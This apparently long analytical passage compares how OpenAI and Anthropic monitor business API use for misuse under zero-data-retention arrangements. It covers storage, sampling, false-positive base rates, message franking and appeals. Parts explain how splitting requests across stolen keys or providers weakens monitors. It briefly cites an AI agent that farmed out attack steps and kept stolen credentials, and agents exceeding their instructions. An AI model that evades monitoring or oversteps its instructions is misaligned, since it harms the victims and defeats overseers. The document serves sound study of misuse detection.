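1. Classifiers check each interaction on its own, as they already did under ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers an interaction for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, software encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
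3. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the record is, but no copy of it.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
5. If they find one, OpenAI receives a category and a severity, and the customer receives the full alert.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to send it the relevant text.

If customers turn on their own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't open a record. The index entries are still derived records. They contain no text, but they show which interactions OpenAI selected for review, so they could reveal which customers it suspects most.

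Storing only some of the text exposes less of it and may not weaken detection much. Monitors given only the most suspicious messages did well in tests by Brown and colleagues and by Azarafrooz. But the first classifier can refer a request only if it detects something odd about it, which decomposition is meant to prevent. Requests it misses are stored only if the sampling rule selects them.

The chance of detecting misuse spread across many requests therefore depends heavily on the sampling rate. Suppose a thief uses a company's stolen key to send forty requests, none of which looks suspicious alone. If the rule selects 1% of requests at random, there is a 6% chance that it stores at least two of them, the fewest a monitor could compare. If it selects 10%, the chance rises to 92%, but it also stores ten times as much of everyone else's text.

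| | Anthropic's 30-day default | EFS with every option on | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud account | In the customer's cloud account |
| How much text | All prompts and responses | Prompts and responses in a rolling window | Referred interactions and a sample |
| Storage period | 30 days, or longer if flagged | 30 days, by one account | 30 days |
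| Encryption key | Anthropic's or the cloud company's, with a customer key as an option | The customer's | OpenAI's, plus the customer's as an option |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged conversations, if they are approved reviewers | No conversations | Category and severity |
| Who acts on an alert | Anthropic | The customer | OpenAI and the customer |

Neither system covers the invented fraud ring if its members use ordinary chatbot subscriptions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that PSP doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR. OpenAI and Anthropic keep consumer subscribers' text under their normal rules. The dispute is about businesses that had negotiated stricter rules.

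### OpenAI's other arrangements

OpenAI promised in its August post that it could go on offering ZDR for its most capable models. But in its developer documentation, it reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers after telling them in writing. It can then move those customers to one of two arrangements under which OpenAI itself stores text.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI stores for monitoring | Whether its staff can read the text | Who decides |
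|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts, responses and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | Yes | Applies automatically |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No text | No | Customer, with OpenAI's approval |
| ZDR | No text | No | Customer, with OpenAI's approval |
| ZDR with PSP | No text, but records in the customer's storage | No | Customer, after meeting technical requirements |
| Private Retention with PSP | Encrypted text on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it | OpenAI |
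| Safety Retention | Text that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes | OpenAI, to investigate or prevent severe risks |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR treat the monitoring logs the same way, but differ in what OpenAI stores to make its products work. For example, a developer can ask OpenAI to save a response so that a later request can refer to it. OpenAI will save it under Modified Abuse Monitoring but ignores the instruction under ZDR.

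Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", resembles Anthropic's 30-day rule more closely than the August announcements suggest. Both keep the text on the provider's infrastructure, and the provider can impose either arrangement. OpenAI's version protects customers better in one respect: it excludes human review even of flagged text. But staff may read the text when the law requires it, so customers can't assume that OpenAI would be unable to comply with a court order. Whether it could comply depends on who holds the encryption keys. In August, OpenAI said it was developing storage on its own infrastructure with keys that only the customer controls, but its documentation describes Private Retention simply as encrypted.

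Safety Retention goes further, since OpenAI's staff can read the business customers' conversations that its classifiers flag. OpenAI reserves this for cases of severe risk, whereas Anthropic's default allows staff to read the conversations of any customer of its most capable models who hasn't obtained ZDR or automated review.

OpenAI keeps suspected child abuse images for a person to check, even under ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Private Retention, because American law requires providers to report apparent abuse material. A false match would therefore expose a customer's private image to an OpenAI employee.

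ZDR also depends on which features a company uses. OpenAI's tools for stored conversations and uploaded files aren't eligible, and its servers may hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours so that repeated prompts run faster. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its file service until the developer deletes them, even under a ZDR agreement.

### What Microsoft and Google do

Many businesses use these models through a cloud company, which then becomes part of the monitoring. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models on Azure. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's support site, Azure does not log prompts or use human review for approved ZDR customers. Optional features such as agents and file uploads may still store data, as may the customer's own software.

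For Claude, who runs EFS depends on the cloud. When a customer uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock or a version that Google manages, the cloud company runs EFS itself and the text never leaves that company's environment. Under the 30-day default, text from Bedrock and Google's cloud also stays with Amazon or Google. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come, although Anthropic named it among the supported platforms in September.

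This limits how many companies handle a customer's text, but it probably also splits up the evidence of misuse. Someone with one stolen key for Bedrock, one for Google's cloud and one for Anthropic's own platform would use the same model under three separate monitors.

### Why the companies disagree

Anthropic argues that it needs stored text because misuse can be spread across sessions and accounts. Pogorelec cites an example from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. This case shows why a monitor needs some kind of memory, but it doesn't show that the memory has to be full text or that Anthropic has to hold it.

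OpenAI accepts that monitoring needs context from earlier interactions, and its own system stores text to provide it, but it objects to giving the provider's staff access. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who describes the disagreement as one about evidence. In his view, Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. He said this in August, before Anthropic announced EFS, which gives the customer both the case and the alert.

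Customers' objections are more practical. They told Anthropic that each time a new company holds their data, they must notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and pass internal checks. Some also work under rules about who may read privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. A bank's own reviewers may have the right clearance when Anthropic's do not. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows one company to store personal data for another, under a suitable contract and for a lawful purpose. CX Today therefore overstates the law when it reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data violates privacy rules, including the GDPR.

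Letting these customers hold the text themselves solves a real problem for them. The favourable comments in Anthropic's announcement come from companies that helped design EFS or plan to use it, so they are good evidence that regulated businesses will accept the arrangement, but not evidence of whether it detects misuse.

Critics reply that the text is still stored, just in a different place. The older form of ZDR left no stored text to steal. Convective warns that a company with "zero data retention" may now hold up to 30 days of encrypted AI interactions that its own retention policy has to cover. An intruder who takes over that company's cloud account may be able to get the text, along with any Safety Cases, from which the intruder could learn that someone has noticed.

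*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises a different objection, that the company's software can still read data that employees can't. A monitor has to decrypt text to read it, wherever the text is stored. Customers therefore have to trust that the software does only what the provider promises, and managing their own encryption key doesn't help while the software has permission to use it. Customers could verify the monitor's program if it ran in a secure enclave, as OpenAI intends the model itself to do with Private Inference. At the time of the comparison, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design.

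Customer-held storage also carries a legal risk. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI had no text from zero data retention (ZDR) customers to hand over. With customer-held storage, someone who sues a customer can request the text from that customer. It is unclear whether someone who sues the AI company could also get it. American courts can demand documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", so the answer may depend on whether the AI company's automated access to the customer's storage counts as control.

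### What nobody has measured

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate. The closest published figure comes from Brown and colleagues, whose monitor caught 66% of simulated campaigns, but that monitor compared conversations from every account and used different models. EFS might catch more campaigns because it can read 30 days of a customer's text, or fewer because it may be limited to that one customer's text.

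The false positive rate is also missing, and customers need it to decide how many reviewers to hire. Suppose a company has 20,000 employees who each start ten conversations a day. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1.47% of those conversations, as Brown and colleagues' monitor did at its cautious setting, the company would get an unmanageable 2,940 false alerts a day. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would get 20, which one or two people could review.

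It is also unclear whether either system joins evidence from different customers. Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts", but those accounts could all belong to one customer. OpenAI describes PSP as finding patterns in "related interactions" but doesn't define which interactions count as related.

This gap matters more for stolen API keys than for campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, because fake accounts are unlikely to have approved ZDR agreements. In the earlier worked example, a monitor needed about 144 requests to detect a misuser. A thief who sends 150 requests through one company's key would probably be caught, but one who divides them evenly among five companies' keys sends only 30 through each. If each company's text is stored separately and encrypted with its own key, the monitor can combine the 150 requests only if each customer allows it or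 some derived record leaves each customer's storage.

OpenAI could do a crude version of this with the alerts it already receives. Five customers with a medium-severity "cyber" alert in the same week might be worth investigating, but they won't stand out if a hundred customers get one every week. Adding a keyed hash of the network address to each alert would make the connection much clearer, but OpenAI would also learn more about who is using its customers' accounts.

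Providers could measure detection without reading anyone's conversations. They could ask volunteers to run simulated campaigns from business accounts, mixed in with ordinary work, and publish the share that the monitor caught and how long it took. Anthropic is particularly well placed to do this because it runs both kinds of storage. It could send the same campaigns through accounts under its 30-day default and accounts under EFS, then compare the results to measure how much detection is lost when its own staff can't read the text.

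## Who can check an alert if the provider cannot read the conversation?

If a provider's staff can't read a flagged conversation, the customer or an outside reviewer can check the alert, or the accused user can choose to disclose the text. Alerts need checking because misuse is so rare that most of the people flagged by even a good monitor are innocent.

### How many alerts are wrong

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which misuse the model. If its monitor catches 90% of misusers and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

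| False positive rate | Misusers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

Normally, people sort the true alerts from the false ones by reading the flagged conversations. If they clear 99% of the innocent accounts and confirm 8 of the 9 misusers, the provider will act against 8 misusers and about 10 innocent customers. At ten minutes an alert, this takes one person about a month. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, even as automated review improves.

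Without that step, the provider can suspend all 1,009 accounts, ignore them all, or require stronger evidence before raising an alert. In the earlier example, cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would take about 50 more requests from each misuser, or ten days at 5 requests a day. More evidence won't clear the privacy lawyer in that example, though someone reading her conversations might clear her as soon as they saw a client's name and a case number.

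A second AI model could do some of the checking by reading the flagged text inside the sealed system. It would help only where its mistakes differed from the first model's. If both models confuse toxicology with poisoning, toxicologists will stay flagged, and the provider's staff may not find out until a toxicologist complains.

### Review by the customer

A customer often knows things that a provider's reviewer couldn't learn from the conversation, such as whether it hired someone to test its security or whether anyone was working at 3 a.m. A large bank has investigators who can follow up an alert, but a ten-person start-up may not, and the person who receives the alert there may be the one who caused it.

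| Who is behind the misuse | Does the customer want to find out? | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with a stolen key | Yes, since the customer pays the bill | Whether any employee sent the requests |
| A rogue employee | Usually | The employee's job and current projects |
| An AI agent that exceeds its instructions | Yes | The task that someone gave it |
| A user of the customer's own product | Not always, since users bring in money | Whatever it knows about that user |
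| The customer itself | No | Everything, but the alert warns it |

Even an honest company has a conflict of interest. If it confirms misuse, it may lose access to the model, have to notify its own clients, or create evidence for a lawsuit. If nobody checks, dismissing the alert has no consequences. The provider could require an answer to each serious alert and compare customers' answers without seeing any text. If similar companies confirm one alert in ten, a company that dismisses 50 in a row would stand out, because the chance of 50 false alerts in a row would be about 0.5%. There might still be an innocent explanation, such as an unusual line of work.

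Customer review is weakest when the customer resells access. OpenAI's developer documentation makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules. A bank can do that for its staff, but a reseller may not know who its users are. Some software companies build products on these models and promise their clients confidentiality. Such a company might receive an alert when only its client knows whether the user had permission for the flagged activity. If the company has promised not to read its clients' text, it can't check the alert any better than the AI provider can.

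Sanchit Vir Gogia, the analyst quoted by CBINEWS, considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but sees verification as the hard part. He thinks ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer rather than removing it.

### Proving that disclosed text is genuine

A customer may answer an alert by showing the provider the conversation. A provider that kept no copy can't tell whether the customer has edited it. Message franking solves this problem for encrypted messaging. Facebook introduced it so that people could report abusive messages the company couldn't read, and Eskandarian, in *Abuse Reporting for Metadata-Hiding Communication Based on Secret Sharing*, reports that major encrypted platforms have adopted it. In simplified form, it works as follows:

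1. The sender's app picks a random key *k* and computes a commitment, *c* = *H*(*k*, *m*), which is a hash of the key and the message *m* together. It encrypts *m* and *k* for the recipient and sends *c* alongside them.
2. The platform can't read the message. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a tag from *c*, the sender's identity and the time, and passes everything on.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that *m* and *k* produce *c*. If they don't, it rejects the message, so nobody can send something that the recipient can't report.
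4. To report the message, the recipient sends the platform *m*, *k*, *c* and the tag.
5. The platform recomputes the commitment and the tag. If both match, that account really sent that message.

Anyone can test guesses about a message against a plain hash, but testing them against the commitment requires *k*. The random key also gives identical messages different commitments, so a monitor can't use commitments to find repeated prompts.

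No AI provider is known to use message franking, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions it in the announcement of its monitoring system. The idea that it would work for AI services is extrapolated from messaging, but the change looks simple. The provider's server already handles each prompt and response, so it could compute a commitment *c* to them, give the customer the key *k*, and keep only *c* with the account number and time. At 32 bytes each, 30 days of commitments for a billion requests a day would need about 1 terabyte of storage. If the customer later disclosed a conversation and its key, the provider could confirm that the text was unchanged.

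A conversation record can mislead even if each message is proven genuine, because people can leave some out. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) gives the example of a message from Bob that seems to mock Alice's loss because her report omits the earlier message he was answering. Similarly, someone accused of decomposition could disclose thirty harmless requests and withhold the ten that reveal the plan.

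In their solution, the platform counts the messages each person has sent and received and includes the counts in its tags. With four counters for a two-person conversation, a moderator can see the order of the reported messages and how many are missing. Timestamps wouldn't establish the order, because Bob might have sent his message before Alice's reached him. An AI provider would probably need only one counter per account, since every request passes through its servers. The counter would show, for example, that requests 12 to 21 were missing, but not that the person had a second account.

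Franking works in messaging because the recipient of an abusive message has a reason to report it. A chatbot conversation has no such recipient. A criminal won't volunteer the text, and franking can't force a dishonest customer to disclose it. Franking could still help honest customers clear themselves and help an employer prove what a rogue employee did. However, it proves only what someone wrote, not that it was true. If a hacker told the model that a client had authorised the attack, franking could confirm the message but not the authorisation.

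Proof of authorship can also harm users. If anyone could check the tags, a thief could prove that a stolen conversation was real. In the version above, only the platform has the secret key needed to check them. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) aims to let people deny their messages to outsiders while staying accountable to moderators, even on services such as Signal where users can hide who they are. An AI service that accepts anonymous tokens might need something similar. According to Eskandarian, existing methods for services that let users hide their identities require either roughly ten times as much computation or fundamental changes to the system.

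### Appeals in which the user shares text

OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* describes the company's ordinary appeals process, in which OpenAI may tell users why it acted against them and may reconsider its decision using any information they provide. When staff can't read the conversation, the outcome depends much more on what the user sends.

The user first has to know which conversation to send. An alert that says only "Cyber, medium severity" is little help to a developer with 5,000 conversations on file. The full alert that OpenAI sends to business customers should help, though misusers can also learn from a detailed alert what to avoid. The text must also still exist when the customer appeals. If it is deleted after 30 days, a customer who appeals on day 31 may have nothing to show, so a suspended customer needs a way to stop the deletion.

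Sharing text is also hardly voluntary if the alternative is losing the account. A lawyer may have no right to disclose a client's documents, and a patient may prefer losing the account to letting a stranger read about their illness.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of the monitor's accuracy. Suppose the provider suspends all 1,009 accounts in the example, and 200 innocent customers appeal and win. The provider would then have 809 suspensions on record that had not been overturned, but only 9 of them would be correct.

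### An independent reviewer

A provider could instead send flagged conversations to an outside organisation that reads them and returns only a verdict. That organisation could adopt the controls Anthropic places on its own reviewers, which include a log of every access and software that prevents reviewers from copying, exporting or downloading conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The provider and the outside organisation could also each hold part of the decryption key, so neither could open a conversation alone. With a threshold like the one in Apple's photo plan, even the two together couldn't open anything until enough evidence had built up.

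The provider could measure the reviewer's error rate by mixing in test alerts, some from simulated misuse campaigns and some from simulated legitimate work. Customers could inspect the access log to check that the reviewer opened only flagged conversations.

The monitor's accuracy determines how many innocent customers lose privacy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the reviewer reads the conversations of 1,000 innocent customers to find 9 misusers. At 0.001%, the reviewer reads the conversations of only 10. A provider therefore needs an accurate monitor even if it has plenty of reviewers.

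An outside reviewer is also one more organisation that a court can question or an intruder can attack. Many regulated customers told Anthropic that anyone who reviews their text has to be on their own staff. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers an outside reviewer in its announcement. For regulated customers, a more realistic option might be an auditor who works on their premises and under their rules but reports the verdict to the provider.

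### Smaller responses than a ban

A provider that can't tell which alerts are true can choose a response that does little harm to innocent customers. It could limit the number of requests, apply a stricter classifier, or ask for proof of identity. Suppose it asks all 1,009 flagged customers to verify their identity, and 95% of the honest ones pass but only 30% of the misusers do. About 50 honest customers and 6 misusers would fail, so about 1 in 9 of those who failed would be misusers, compared with less than 1 in 100 of those flagged. But 3 misusers would keep their access, and some of the 50 honest customers would fail only because they lacked the right documents.

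A provider can easily reverse a rate limit, but the limit won't stop someone who needs only a few more answers. A stricter classifier can block those answers, though it also prevents toxicologists from getting answers about their own field.

A provider could also start storing a suspected customer's text in readable form, as OpenAI can under Safety Retention. The customer gets written notice in advance, which is fair to an honest business but gives a misuser time to stop, or switch to another company's model, before OpenAI reads anything.

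### Legal duties that override the promises

US law requires a provider to report apparent child sexual abuse material once it knows about the material, and to preserve what it reports for a year. This reporting duty is why OpenAI keeps flagged images even under zero data retention (ZDR). The law doesn't require providers to search for such material. It is less clear whether an alert that gives only a "child safety" category would count as knowledge when staff can't read the text that triggered it.

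American authorities can ask a provider to keep its existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can renew the request for another 90 days. Anthropic makes an exception to its 30-day deletion rule for text the law requires it to keep. If the customer holds the text, investigators may have to approach the customer, which could warn a suspect.

In a life-threatening emergency, American law lets a provider give the authorities a conversation without a court order. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company investigates signs of serious real-world harm in more depth and refers cases to law enforcement when appropriate. A provider that has only an account number and the label "violence, high" can pass those on, but it can't tell the police who is in danger or when.

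### Wrongful suspension or missed harm

When a provider acts on evidence it cannot read, the accused may be innocent and nobody at the provider can tell. A suspension can also hurt people who never used the model. If a hospital's software relies on a suspended account, it may stop working for every doctor there. The European Union's GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in some decisions that software makes alone, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Losing a chatbot subscription might not qualify, but losing an account that someone needs for work might. An employee who sees only "fraud, high" could approve a suspension but could hardly judge whether it was right.

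One argument for letting someone read the conversation is that a few cases are serious enough to justify many mistakes. Another is that reading it can do more than suspending the account, since a reader might identify an intended victim or an accomplice, while a suspended attacker can open an account elsewhere.

Given the base rates and a false positive rate of 0.1%, suspending every flagged account is worthwhile only if stopping one misuser prevents at least 111 times as much harm as one wrongful suspension causes. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the figure is about 1.1. Few people would suspend 111 honest job-seekers to stop one person using fake cover letters, but many would accept that number of wrongful suspensions to stop someone making a biological weapon.

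The provider could therefore require less evidence to suspend a user when the suspected misuse is more severe. But the same software produces both the alert and the severity label. If it misclassifies a vaccine researcher as a weapons maker, it will also label her case as severe, and the provider will suspend her on weaker evidence than it would need to suspend a suspected fraudster.
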